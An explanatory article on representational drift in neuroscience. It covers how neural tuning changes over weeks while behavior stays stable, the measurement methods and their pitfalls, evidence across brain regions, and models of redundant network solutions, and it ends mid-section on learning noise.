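# Representational drift: how neural codes change while behavior stays the same

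## What is representational drift, and how is it measured?

Representational drift is a gradual change, over days and weeks, in how the activity of neurons relates to a familiar task, place or stimulus, without a matching change in the animal's behavior. Neuroscientists have reported it in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, and in several areas of the cortex. These reports are hard to reconcile with the common view that the same group of neurons becomes active every time an animal recalls what it has learned. They also complicate the search for neural signals of goals or values, because the cells that carry such a signal one month may not carry it the next.

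Much of the evidence concerns *tuning*, the way one neuron's activity depends on a variable. A neuron in a running mouse might fire rapidly two meters into a corridor and hardly at all elsewhere, so a plot of its firing against position has a peak at two meters. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning continually with representational drift* that such tuning curves are the traditional way to describe a cell's response to sights, places or movements. A single neuron covers only part of the corridor, and its response varies from run to run, but a few hundred neurons together cover the whole corridor. Their joint activity at any moment is a list of numbers, one per neuron, and the *population code* is the way this list varies with the task. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, similarly use "representation" to mean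 neural activity that correlates with the stimuli, actions and cognitive variables of a task.

A *decoder*, or readout, is a rule that turns the list of numbers into an estimate, for instance of where the mouse is. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activity z of each neuron by a weight w and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N

The experimenter fits the decoder's weights on trials where the true position is known, then tests them on held-out trials. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, preferred a linear decoder because a single neuron with inputs from a few hundred others could compute roughly the same sum. A decoder that works shows that the information is present in a form the brain could easily use, but not that the brain uses it.

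To detect drift, an experimenter has to find the same neurons again weeks later. Older experiments commonly recorded different cells on different days, so they could not show whether any given cell had changed. Calcium imaging made it practical to follow the same cells for weeks. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and a neuron that carries the gene for a suitable sensor protein then glows more brightly. A two-photon microscope films many cells at once through a small glass window in the skull. Researchers often add a second, red protein whose glow does not depend on activity, which gives them a fixed picture of the tissue. *What memory has to balance*, from the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, explains that the two colors together allow a laboratory to identify the same cells from session to session. Calcium imaging gives an indirect estimate of how a neuron's firing rate rises and falls,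 and cannot reliably pick out single spikes.

### The T-maze experiment

Most later work on drift refers back to *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* by Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017). They studied five mice, each running on a foam ball with its head held still, in front of a screen that showed a virtual corridor ending in a T-junction. The corridor walls were either black or white at the start of a run, followed by a gray striped stretch that was the same on every trial and took up half of the maze's 4.5 meters. At the junction, the mouse had to turn right if the starting walls had been black and left if they had been white. A correct turn earned a drop of sweetened milk. Training took four to eight weeks, and imaging began only once the mice were good at the task.

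The team filmed the posterior parietal cortex, a region between the areas that process sensation and those that produce movement. They filmed the same patch of tissue in each mouse almost daily for three to eight weeks, typically recording 100 to 300 neurons over about 200 trials a day. They outlined the cells separately in each day's film, used an algorithm to rank the likely matches between days, and then checked the matches by eye. If they could not confidently identify a cell on a given day, they left it out of that day's data. The method was still biased, because a neuron had to show some activity to appear in the film, so a cell that went entirely silent would drop out of the comparison. The team acknowledges that its counts of cells gaining and losing activity may therefore be too low.

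They also checked that the region mattered to the task. In a separate group of mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons there, which quieted the region's other neurons. Correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance, and the effect was similar weeks after the mice had reached their best performance. Silencing the region during the first half of the run impaired performance, while silencing it during the second half had no significant effect. They caution that the effects of such silencing can spread beyond the targeted region.

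On any single day, each neuron tended to be active briefly, at its own place in the maze. When the team sorted the cells by the position of their peak activity, the plot showed a clean diagonal from the start of the corridor to the end. The diagonal disappeared when they applied the same sorting to recordings from later weeks, but sorting those recordings anew produced another diagonal, made up of different cells. Rule and colleagues report in their 2020 reanalysis that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning had changed their tuning after two weeks, and 80% had over the 30 days examined. Some set of neurons still covered the whole maze every day, because cells without a peak acquired one about as fast as others lost theirs.

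The neurons that carried information about trial type also changed from day to day. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of active neurons distinguished black-wall trials from white-wall trials better than chance. Only about 2% of the neurons followed over many days did so on every day the team could identify them. Cells mostly started or stopped carrying this information, and just under 5% switched from significantly preferring one trial type to significantly preferring the other.

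### Drift, noise, learning and remapping

*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) defines drift as cumulative change in a neural population's tuning that learning and observed behavior cannot fully explain.

Drift is cumulative, which distinguishes it from noise. Neurons never respond identically twice, so any two recordings will differ. Suppose a neuron's preferred position is fixed, and each day's measurement of it has an independent error with variance σ². The squared difference between two days' measurements then averages 2σ², whether the days are adjacent or a month apart. If the preferred position instead takes a random step of variance s² every night, the squared difference after n days averages 2σ² + ns², which grows with the interval. In a real maze, this growth has to level off once a cell's tuning bears no relation to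 where it began. Two sessions are never enough to establish drift, because they can't show whether the difference grows with the interval. It did grow in the T-maze data. To detect this growth, van der Veldt and colleagues recommend long recordings with as many sessions as possible.

Learning is harder to exclude. Van der Veldt and colleagues call a change in representation learning or forgetting if the animal gets better or worse at the task, and reserve "drift" for change at constant performance. Micou and O'Leary add that a drifting code does not become more precise or efficient over time, so a population that came to do the same job with fewer cells would not fit their description. But such criteria cover only the task under study. A laboratory mouse continues to have other experiences, and Rule and colleagues note in the 2019 review that the recorded neurons are probably involved in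 those too. Apparent drift in one task could therefore come from learning something else. *Stability through plasticity* (2025), a modeling study, argues that if ongoing learning causes drift, the same biological process underlies both, which makes them hard to separate experimentally.

Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice a third wall pattern and then a fourth, each with its own correct turn, while the mice kept performing the original task. Introducing a new pattern made the neurons' activity change somewhat faster within a session, but the day-to-day rate of change stayed about the same, so learning within the task, at least, did not determine that rate. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were also more likely than a random sample to have recently responded to the old ones, so the new associations were not confined to a separate group of previously inactive neurons.

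Drift also differs from *remapping*, the abrupt change in hippocampal activity when an animal enters a new environment. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* gives the example of a mouse placed in a new chamber. Drift happens even in a familiar chamber where nothing has changed.

Micou and O'Leary take the definition of drift to imply that a decoder fitted on one day and then left unchanged will get worse, but this is open to dispute. *Stability through plasticity* models drift as random movement only in directions that do not affect the readout, and under that assumption a fixed decoder would never get worse. Both accounts describe neurons whose tuning changes while behavior stays the same, so it is better to measure how much real drift disturbs a fixed decoder than to assume an answer from the definition.

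### Three measures that can disagree

Laboratories usually measure drift in one of three ways, and Driscoll and colleagues used a version of each. They correlated each cell's tuning across days. They measured turnover in the code by counting how many of the cells that had a peak or carried information on one day still did on another. They also trained a decoder on one day's data and tested it on later days.

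An invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie. Take a corridor with four places and a microscope that has six neurons in view. On day 1 four of them are active, with these firing rates at places 1 to 4:

| Neuron | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Neurons E and F are silent. A decoder can distinguish the first half of the corridor from the second by computing A + B − C − D and outputting "first half" whenever the total is positive. On day 1 the total is 10, 10, −10 and −10, so the decoder is right everywhere. With the decoder left unchanged, one of three things could have happened by day 20.

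| Change by day 20 | Mean tuning correlation with day 1 | Day-1 cells still active | Places the day-1 decoder gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap tuning curves; so do C and D | 0.16 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B and D fall silent; E and F take over their curves | 0.5, or 1 if silent cells are left out | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C and D each fire 6 more at every place | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

After the swap, every cell has a new preferred place and the correlation has fallen sharply. The decoder is unaffected because it uses only the sum of A and B and the sum of C and D. When E and F replace B and D, half of the original cells have left the code. E and F have no weight in the old decoder, but A and C still keep the total on the correct side of zero. The last change does not affect turnover or correlation, because adding a constant to a curve does not change its shape. But the decoder's total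 is now negative at all four places, so its output is always "second half", which is no better than guessing.

A paper that reports one of these numbers has therefore not reported the others. The threshold also matters, because a cell whose peak is near the limit of statistical significance will seem to gain and lose that peak through noise alone. Driscoll and colleagues guarded against this by counting a peak as present only at 99% confidence, and as lost only if it later fell below 95%. Even so, only about 83% of peaks matched between odd-numbered and even-numbered trials from a single session. Figures for change over weeks need to be read against this kind of mismatch within a session. Leenoy Meshulam, a modeler who helped to organize a meeting on drift in April 2023, told The Transmitter that laboratories had been reporting "different things across the board".

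### What counts as stable behavior

Whether behavior stays the same, the other half of the definition, also depends on what an experimenter records. For the T-maze mice, the first measure was the share of correct turns. Driscoll and colleagues required more than 70% correct for over 20 consecutive days before using an animal's data, and Rule and colleagues, in their 2019 review, put actual performance above 90% for weeks. The mice were also nearly perfect on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

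A score like this misses differences in how the mouse moves. A mouse can take the same turn after running faster or hugging one wall, and a neuron that follows running speed would then seem to change its tuning to place. To account for this, the team built a statistical model of each neuron. They derived 144 predictors from the mouse's position, its running, the wall pattern, the reward and the timing of the trial, fitted the neuron's activity to them on one day, and tested whether the fitted model could predict the same neuron's activity on another. If only the mouse's running had changed, the old model should still have worked, because running was among its inputs. Over long intervals, the models did no better on average than one that assumed constant activity. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship to behavior over a full 20-day span. In a cruder check, the team also found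 that population activity differed more between distant days than between the trials on which the mice behaved least alike.

This is good evidence against the simplest behavioral explanation. Neurons driven mainly by an unrecorded variable would rarely have entered the analysis, because their models would have fit poorly from the start. However, the authors note that an unrecorded variable could be correlated with a recorded one on some days and not on others, and a steady relationship would then look like a changed one in the model. They give the animal's mental state as an example. The recorded turns and running speeds would not show whether a mouse had become less thirsty or had begun to attend to a different part of the scene.

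Later experiments have tested more closely whether changes in behavior explain drift, since "no change in behavior" only means no change in the behavior that was measured. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), mice moved through a maze attached to a robotic headstage that recorded their position, velocity and acceleration and the forces they applied. If altered movement were the cause, neural activity should have changed most at the places in the maze where behavior had changed most, but it changed at a similar rate everywhere. By contrast, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the apparent drift in vision to changes in how an animal samples an unchanged scene.

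### The quarrel over the words

About a hundred neuroscientists attended the April 2023 meeting at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and they disagreed about what both "representation" and "drift" meant. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objected to the whole framework. He told The Transmitter that the brain's job is to adapt, even without formal learning, so it was never reasonable to expect constant responses to constant conditions. He also said that using a single label for every such change makes people who study quite different processes misunderstand one another.

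Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, keep the term for consistency with earlier work but argue that both "representational" and "drift" assume too much. In physics, a drifting particle has a net direction, while a diffusing one spreads at random, and nobody had established which of these the neurons resemble, if either. Later evidence supports their objection to "drift". Micou and O'Leary reanalyzed the T-maze recordings and found one neuron whose preferred place moved gradually along the maze over 14 days and another whose preferred place stayed the same and then jumped. Across the data, there were more sudden jumps than a random walk with Gaussian steps would produce.

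Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey object more fundamentally to the word "representation", and would rather describe neural activity as interacting with the world. The word suggests that the brain holds an internal map of the outside world, and that the map is what changes. But a mouse that has learned to turn right at a signal needs only neural activity that leads to a right turn, not a lasting image of the signal. That activity might correlate with the wall pattern one month and less so the next, even if no map has changed.

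The correlational definition that Rule, O'Leary and Harvey gave in 2019 avoids most of this, since it makes no claim about maps. But it leaves open whether the activity that correlates with a task also produces the behavior. The silencing experiment suggests that the behavior depends on the parietal cortex as a whole, because the mice could not do the task properly without it. The experiment doesn't show which cells the behavior depends on, because the light quieted stable and unstable neurons together. In their 2017 paper, Driscoll and colleagues left that question to future experiments.

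## Is the drift real, and which brain areas show it?

Many neuroscientists dismissed the first reports of drift, in the 2000s, as experimental error. According to The Transmitter, they suspected that electrodes had slipped and begun to record different cells, or that the analysis was wrong. Unnoticed changes in how the animals moved, paid attention or looked at the scene could also have been the cause. The T-maze experiment partly answered these doubts, but only for one region in five mice. Later experiments tested them in other brain regions with other instruments, and some found neurons that hardly drift at all.

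### Are they the same cells?

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. In a study published in 2013, neuroscientists tracked place cells in freely moving mice with a skull-mounted microscope that weighed less than two grams. Four mice ran back and forth along a familiar 84-centimeter track in ten sessions over 45 days. About 31% of all 2,960 cells counted were active on any one day, but the active group kept changing. More than half of the cells were active in only one or two sessions, and 2.8% were active in all ten. A cell that had a place field in one session had about a 25% chance of having one again after five days and a 15% chance after thirty.

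Software that paired the wrong cells would produce the same kind of turnover. The team estimated its alignment error at under one micrometer, and the centers of the closest cells were at least six micrometers apart. The place fields provided a better check. When a cell had a place field in two sessions, the field was almost always in the same spot. The median shift was 3.5 centimeters, and a typical field was 24 centimeters wide. Wrongly paired cells would have had fields scattered along the whole track. These cells seemed to drop out of the code and keep the same place fields when they returned, unlike many of the parietal neurons in the T-maze.

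Later hippocampal studies found that place fields moved more. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022) describes several long-term experiments in which most cells changed their firing rates or the location of their fields within days. By some measures, two maps of the same place made at different times differed as much as maps of two different places. A minority of cells kept their tuning for months. Researchers largely agree that the hippocampal code changes, but they agree less on whether individual cells move their fields or mostly fall silent and return.

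Another limitation of the 2013 experiment was that its calcium sensor detected bursts of spikes well but single spikes poorly, so a cell that switched from bursts to isolated spikes would have looked silent. The team thought such switching was unlikely to explain the turnover but could not rule it out.

Electrodes avoid this problem because they record the spikes themselves. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) used them to record from the piriform cortex, a smell area where each odor activates its own scattered set of neurons. The team inserted a silicon probe with 32 recording sites and cemented it to the skull to keep it from shifting. They tracked 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, they presented a panel of four or eight odors to the awake mice, seven times each. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded to the panel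 in the same way throughout.

Researchers tell neurons apart in electrode recordings largely by the shape of their voltage spikes, which can change over time. Here the shapes barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.97 between a neuron's spike shape on day 0 and on day 32, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. If the probe had lost some neurons and started recording others, the neurons with less stable spike shapes should have shown larger changes in their odor responses, but they did not.

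Another experiment provided evidence that did not depend on spike shapes. Schoonover and colleagues gave five mice one set of odors every day for 32 days, and from day 16 also tested them with unfamiliar odors. The team measured responses to both sets in the same neurons during the same sessions, and responses to the familiar odors drifted less than half as fast. If the probe had been recording different cells each week, both sets of responses would have changed at the same rate.

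*Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (Marks and Goard, 2021) makes a similar comparison in the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes (V1). The researchers filmed neurons in 12 mice as they watched the same moving stripes (gratings) at 12 orientations and the same 30-second natural movie about once a week for five to seven weeks. They inspected every cell by eye in every session and kept 4,143 of 5,689 candidates. About a fifth of the cells responded reliably to both stimuli. In these cells, responses to the gratings stayed fairly constant, while peaks in the response to the movie appeared and disappeared. A tracking error would have disrupted the grating responses too.

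Surgery is a less obvious possible cause of drift. Cutting a window in the skull can inflame the tissue beneath it, which may make neurons gain and lose connections faster than usual. Marks and Goard therefore repeated their experiment in four mice whose skulls they had thinned but not opened. The movie responses again drifted more than the grating responses, by a similar margin.

The newest evidence comes from an attempt to change the drift. The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus whose signals influence place cells in another part, CA1. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus while mice visited familiar virtual environments, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. This suggests that the drift is not just measurement error, because inhibiting cells in one area is unlikely to make a microscope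 or a matching algorithm more accurate in another.

### Does the change outgrow the noise?

Noise alone can make stable neurons look unstable, but unlike drift it does not build up over weeks. The changes in piriform cortex did build up. Schoonover and colleagues measured how well each neuron's response to an odor on one day predicted its response to the same odor on another. Within a single day, R², the share of the variation that the prediction captures, was 0.94. It fell to 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16, 0.22 after 24 and 0.08 after 32. The proportion of neurons that responded to any given odor barely changed over the same period, so the cortex had not simply become less responsive.

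The team also trained a linear decoder on the activity in one session to identify the odor. Using only the 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, the decoder was right 74% of the time on day 0 and 33% on day 32, compared with 25% for guessing. Training it on several earlier days together did not help. This suggests that no small group of steady neurons carried enough information to identify the odor, because a decoder with several days of data could have learned to rely on such a group.

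For vision, Marks and Goard built the noise into their measure. They calculated how well a neuron's responses matched across trials within one session (W), and how well they matched across two sessions (B). The drift index is

drift index = (W − B) / (W + B)

If a neuron's responses correlate at 0.6 across trials, both within a session and between sessions, its index is 0, however noisy the neuron is. If the correlation between sessions drops to 0.2, the index is 0.5. Among cells that responded to both stimuli, the average index was higher for the movie than for the gratings in every later session. The researchers also identified each cell's separate bursts of response and compared the first two sessions with the last two. About 73% of the bursts evoked by gratings kept their size, compared with 54% of those evoked by the movie.

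The average pattern did not hold in every mouse. In three of the twelve, the difference between movie and gratings was small or not significant. In another three, movie responses had a higher index from early on, but the gap did not steadily widen. The gap grew progressively in only six mice, as would be expected from a cumulative process. Age did not explain why these six differed from the others, and Marks and Goard could not find what did.

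Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, studied far more neurons over fewer days. They analyzed public recordings from the Allen Institute, which had shown the same natural movies to hundreds of mice. One set used calcium imaging to record nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas, with three sessions per mouse on different days. The other used electrodes to record nearly 100,000 neurons in 58 mice, with one session per mouse. In all six areas and both kinds of recording, the population's responses to the same moment of a movie grew less alike over minutes as well as days.

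Deitch and colleagues then separated two changes that a population measure combines. A neuron may become more or less active overall, or it may come to prefer a different moment of the movie. They measured the first change by correlating the cells' overall activity rates between sessions, and the second by correlating the shape of each cell's response over the course of the movie. The correlation between rates declined significantly with the number of days between sessions in every area, while the correlation between response shapes showed only a modest trend. For gratings, tuning in most areas did not change measurably even when the rates did.

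So much of the drift in visual cortex may consist of changes in how strongly neurons respond. *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* (2021) similarly describes V1 responses to a movie as brief episodes of activity that vary in strength. This drift is milder than in piriform cortex, where the set of neurons that identified an odor had almost completely changed within a month. Deitch and colleagues found that firing rates also drifted when there was no visual stimulus, so this part of the change may not concern vision at all.

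### Movement, alertness and gaze

Running and arousal affect neurons across much of the brain, so if a mouse is calmer in its fifth session than in its first, activity in many areas will differ even if their responses to images have not changed. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) found apparent drift in many regions, including hippocampal area CA1, while mice viewed natural images. But the CA1 neurons did not reliably represent the images to begin with, so the apparent drift there must reflect something other than a change in how they represent images.

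Deitch and colleagues checked for this. In their recordings, running speed, pupil size and overall activity all fell slightly after the first few showings of a movie, which suggests that the mice were settling down. The decline in similarity remained when the team left those showings out. Across days, the distributions of running speed and pupil size stayed much the same. These checks rule out a general drowsiness that deepens from session to session, but they are less informative about whether a mouse was alert at the same moments of the movie each time.

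Schoonover and colleagues argued more generally that arousal rises and falls, so its effects should vary around an average, whereas the piriform changes kept accumulating for a month. A state that changes slowly in one direction, such as growing boredom with the apparatus, could still explain this, but it would have had to affect responses to unfamiliar odors more than twice as much as responses to familiar ones within the same session.

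Researchers can also try to hold behavior and surroundings constant. A mouse on a real track meets slightly different smells, sounds and lighting each day, and place cells may respond to these. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports an experiment that used virtual reality to control what mice sensed through several senses at once. Place cells still drifted, and differences in the sensory environment or in behavior had no detectable effect on how fast they drifted. A cell's excitability, or how readily it fires, best predicted its drift over the following days, with more excitable cells drifting less.

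This is the most direct answer to the suspicion that hippocampal drift comes from sloppy experimental conditions. The excitability result fits less well with the 2013 experiment, which found no relation between how often or how strongly a cell was active and how many sessions it appeared in. The earlier sensor detected single spikes poorly, which may partly explain the difference. The excitability result may also reflect detection, because an excitable cell is easier to detect and so will less often seem to vanish from the code when it has only become hard to see.

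*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* took the opposite approach, letting movement vary but measuring it closely. The study filmed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice, in 14 sessions over 47 days, as the animals followed a fixed path around a figure-8 maze in the robotic headstage. The neurons were in the retrosplenial cortex, which is important for navigation, and in visual, somatosensory and motor areas. Population activity at the same place in the maze had a correlation of 0.47 between adjacent sessions and 0.12 between the most distant ones. An exponential curve with a time constant of 9.5 sessions fitted the decline well, which means the correlation fell to a little over a third of its initial value in roughly 33 days.

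The researchers then used the headstage's recordings to work out how much the mice's behavior had changed between each pair of sessions, and subtracted the neural change this could predict. The time constant rose to 11.4 sessions, or about 40 days. Changes in behavior had therefore made the drift look somewhat faster than it was, but most of the drift remained after this correction.

Two features of the experiment call for some caution. First, the team moved the reward from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so the last four sessions did not repeat the earlier ones exactly. Second, they filmed all four regions through one window with one microscope. The regions tended to drift faster or slower than expected in the same sessions. Their deviations had an average correlation of 0.66, or 0.58 after the team allowed for behavior. The researchers take this as a sign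 that the cortex drifts in a coordinated way, but a shift in the image, or a change in the animal's state that did not show in its movements, would also have affected the regions together.

Gaze is harder to deal with. Where the eye lands affects what it sees of a movie much more than what it sees of gratings, so a gradual change in where a mouse looks would produce what Marks and Goard found. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* tested part of this idea on people. Fourteen adults looked freely at photographs in six sessions, spread over an average of three weeks, while a camera tracked their eyes. Over time, they concentrated on smaller parts of the familiar pictures, and their gaze patterns differed more between sessions that were further apart.

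The researchers used CORnet-S, an artificial network loosely modeled on the primate visual system, rather than recording neurons. They dimmed the parts of each photograph that a participant had not looked at in a given session and fed the result into the network. The network's connections stayed fixed, yet its activity also grew more dissimilar with the interval between sessions. This shows that a change in gaze alone can produce something that looks like drift.

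It does not show that gaze produces much of the drift in real brains. The interval between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the participants' gaze patterns. Mice also lack a fovea, the small area of sharp vision that humans point at whatever interests them. Marks and Goard had tracked the pupils of four mice and found few large eye movements, and no clear relation between changes in eye movement and drift. In another test with four mice, they mapped which part of the screen each neuron responded to. Those locations hardly moved over the weeks, and the small shifts were unrelated to the drift index. But each test used only four mice, and an average eye position can hide a change in what the mouse looks at during a particular second of the movie. Of the major reports of drift, those based on natural movies are still the most open to a behavioral explanation.

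With one exception, the sensory experiments also did not check each week that the mice still recognized the stimuli. The mice in the visual studies watched passively, and most of those in the piriform study only smelled what they were given. The exception is an experiment in which Schoonover and colleagues paired one odor with a foot shock. The mice kept retreating from that odor for the rest of the experiment, while their neural responses to it drifted at about 1.2 degrees a day, on a scale where 0 degrees means that two patterns of population activity point in the same direction and 90 degrees means that they are unrelated. Responses to neutral odors drifted at about 1 degree a day, so the odor's importance to the mouse had not made its representation more stable.

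### Neurons that hardly change

Some neurons keep the same responses for as long as researchers have tracked them. The Transmitter cites a 2014 study in which face-responsive neurons in monkeys kept the same responses for up to a year, and 2022 findings that cells in the rat motor cortex are stable over long periods.

The rat experiments are a particularly good test because the behavior was well defined. Six rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and repeated it for weeks in an automated home cage that kept conditions steady. Electrodes recorded continuously from the motor cortex in three rats and, in the other three, from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure that this kind of skill depends on. High-resolution video captured the movements.

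The team compared each neuron's spike timing during the lever presses across days. Among neurons followed for at least two weeks, the average correlation stayed high. Between different neurons it was close to zero, so the high correlation did not come from all cells firing in a similar pattern. Slow changes in movements that didn't affect the task could account for the small amount of drift the team found. With coarser records of behavior, they might have mistaken that drift for a change in the neural code.

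The team found the same stability during an innate behavior that does not depend directly on either structure, which suggests that these neurons don't stay the same just because the rat needs them to press the lever.

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that motor cortex drifted about as fast as visual cortex. This appears to contradict the rat results, but the two studies measured different things. The mouse study filmed neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and measured how their activity depended on the animal's place in a maze, after smoothing the signal over roughly three-quarters of a second. The rat study recorded from a deeper layer and measured when neurons fired during a practiced movement, with smoothing of 15 milliseconds. A motor neuron could keep a fixed relation to a paw movement while its looser relation to places in a maze changed.

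The choice of neurons also affects how much drift a study finds. Marks and Goard warn that electrodes tend to pick up cells that fire a lot, which could make a region look more stable than it is. In their own data, the most responsive cells were slightly more stable than the least responsive ones, and the result was similar for excitable place cells in the virtual reality experiment. This bias may make the motor cortex look more stable than it is, but it can't fully explain that apparent stability, because Schoonover and colleagues also used electrodes and found nearly complete drift.

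Studies of birdsong have produced mixed results. *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* cites HVC, a brain area songbirds use to sing, as an example of long-term stability. Marks and Goard cite work in which HVC's inhibitory neurons were stable and its excitatory neurons less so.

In the smell pathway, the piriform cortex drifts, but the olfactory bulb, which relays signals from the nose to the piriform cortex, changes less. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports that single neurons in the bulb had relatively stable responses to odors over months, in both awake and anesthetized mice. The piriform drift is therefore unlikely to come from unsteady signals upstream.

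These cases suggest that neurons close to the senses or the muscles are stable and those deeper in the brain drift. Timothy O'Leary, one of the organizers of the Janelia meeting, told The Transmitter that drift seems smaller in the auditory, visual and somatosensory cortex than in the hippocampus or the posterior parietal cortex. But the pattern doesn't hold within the visual system, where Deitch and colleagues found that V1 was less stable than LM, an area that receives signals from it, at every timescale they examined. They also found no significant difference in the rate of drift between cortical layers. The stimulus matters too, since the same V1 neuron can respond steadily to gratings but not to a movie. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) likewise notes that the size of the drift varies widely with both the cortical area and the type of stimulus.

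### How opinion has moved

Before the talks began at the 2023 Janelia meeting, attendees voted on possible explanations of drift. Some voted for drift as an unavoidable side effect of learning, and others for drift as a way of encoding information. Five people voted that it was mostly a measurement artifact or the product of weak statistics and poor analysis. By the end of the four days, nobody definitely held that view. However, neuroscientists who spend four days discussing drift are not a neutral sample of their field, and their votes don't settle whether drift is real.

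Researchers have since mostly taken drift's existence for granted and argued about its size and origin. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* recommends that experimenters monitor behavior in detail before attributing a change to the neurons, but it does not deny that neural circuits reorganize. GoodSmith and colleagues still describe the function of drift and the circuits behind it as unknown. The evidence so far for real drift is strongest in the piriform cortex and the hippocampus, where it has survived the most demanding checks. The visual cortex certainly changes over weeks, but the change in what its neurons respond to is smaller and less well established.

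### How much change, and over how long

Nobody can rank brain areas by drift from the published figures, because almost every laboratory measured something different. For example, the figure for both the hippocampus and the piriform cortex is 2.8%, but in the hippocampus it is the share of cells that were active in all ten sessions, and in the piriform cortex it is the share whose odor responses stayed the same. A hippocampal cell could be active in every session and still lose its place field. The correlations can't be compared directly either, because the 0.47 between adjacent sessions in the figure-8 maze includes several days of change as well as noise, while the piriform figure of 0.94 comes from a single day. The only safe comparisons are within a row of the table, or between the two V1 rows, where the animals, cells and methods were the same.

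| Area and task | Animals and method | Time span | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior parietal cortex, virtual T-maze | 5 mice, calcium imaging | 30 days | 80% of cells with strong place tuning changed it |
| Hippocampus (CA1), familiar track | 4 mice, calcium imaging | 30 days | Chance that a place cell has a field again: about 25% after 5 days, 15% after 30 |
| Piriform cortex, odors (Schoonover and colleagues) | 6 mice, electrodes | 32 days | R² between responses: 0.94 within a day, 0.08 after 32 days |
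| Olfactory bulb, odors (*Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*) | Mice, calcium imaging | Months | Relatively stable |
| V1, gratings (Marks and Goard) | 12 mice, calcium imaging | 5–7 weeks | 27% of response bursts grew or shrank |
| V1, natural movie (Marks and Goard) | The same 12 mice | 5–7 weeks | 46% of response bursts grew or shrank |
| Six visual areas, natural movies (Deitch and colleagues) | Hundreds of mice, calcium imaging | 3 sessions on different days | Clear decline in the correlation of activity rates, modest trend in tuning |
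| Retrosplenial, visual, somatosensory and motor cortex, figure-8 maze (*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*) | 6 mice, calcium imaging | 47 days | Population correlation: 0.47 between adjacent sessions, 0.12 between the most distant |
| Motor cortex and dorsolateral striatum, lever pressing | 6 rats, electrodes | 2 weeks or more | Correlation of each cell's spike timing stays high |
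| Face-responsive neurons (The Transmitter) | Monkeys | Up to a year | Hardly any |

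## Why do neurons keep changing after learning has finished?

Neurons can keep changing without affecting behavior because many different settings of their connections compute the same function. The smallest example is a chain with a single hidden neuron between the input and the output:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input

The weight w₁ is the strength of the connection into the hidden neuron, and w₂ is the strength of the connection out of it. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the output is still 6, but the hidden neuron's activity rises from 2 to 3. The output stays the same only because both weights changed. If the readout weight w₂ had stayed at 3, the output would have been 9.

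Any two weights that multiply to 6 will do, and on a graph of w₂ against w₁ they form a curve. The equivalent in a larger network is the *solution manifold*, the set of all connection strengths that make the network compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived it in full for networks with one hidden layer and no thresholds, where

y = W₂W₁x

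Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and the hidden activity is h = W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any matrix that has an inverse, the output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so the output stays the same, but the hidden activity changes from h to Qh. In the one-neuron chain, Q was 1.5. In a larger network, Q can swap the roles of two neurons or spread one neuron's role over many.

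When Braun and colleagues moved such a network at random along its solution manifold, the hidden activity changed continuously while the output stayed the same. They found one setting at which the hidden activity for a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the network solved its task just as well. These networks lack the thresholds that real neurons have, but networks with thresholds are redundant too. For instance, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections never changes the output.

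Redundancy makes drift possible, but something still has to move the connections. Researchers disagree about what that is.

### Noise in ongoing learning

An animal that has mastered a task may still adjust its connections a little after every trial. Each trial is an imperfect sample of the task, so these adjustments are noisy. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) asked whether this noise is enough to cause drift. Their network learns to reproduce its input through a larger hidden layer. After each random sample, the learning rule adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on that sample. The rule also penalizes large weights.

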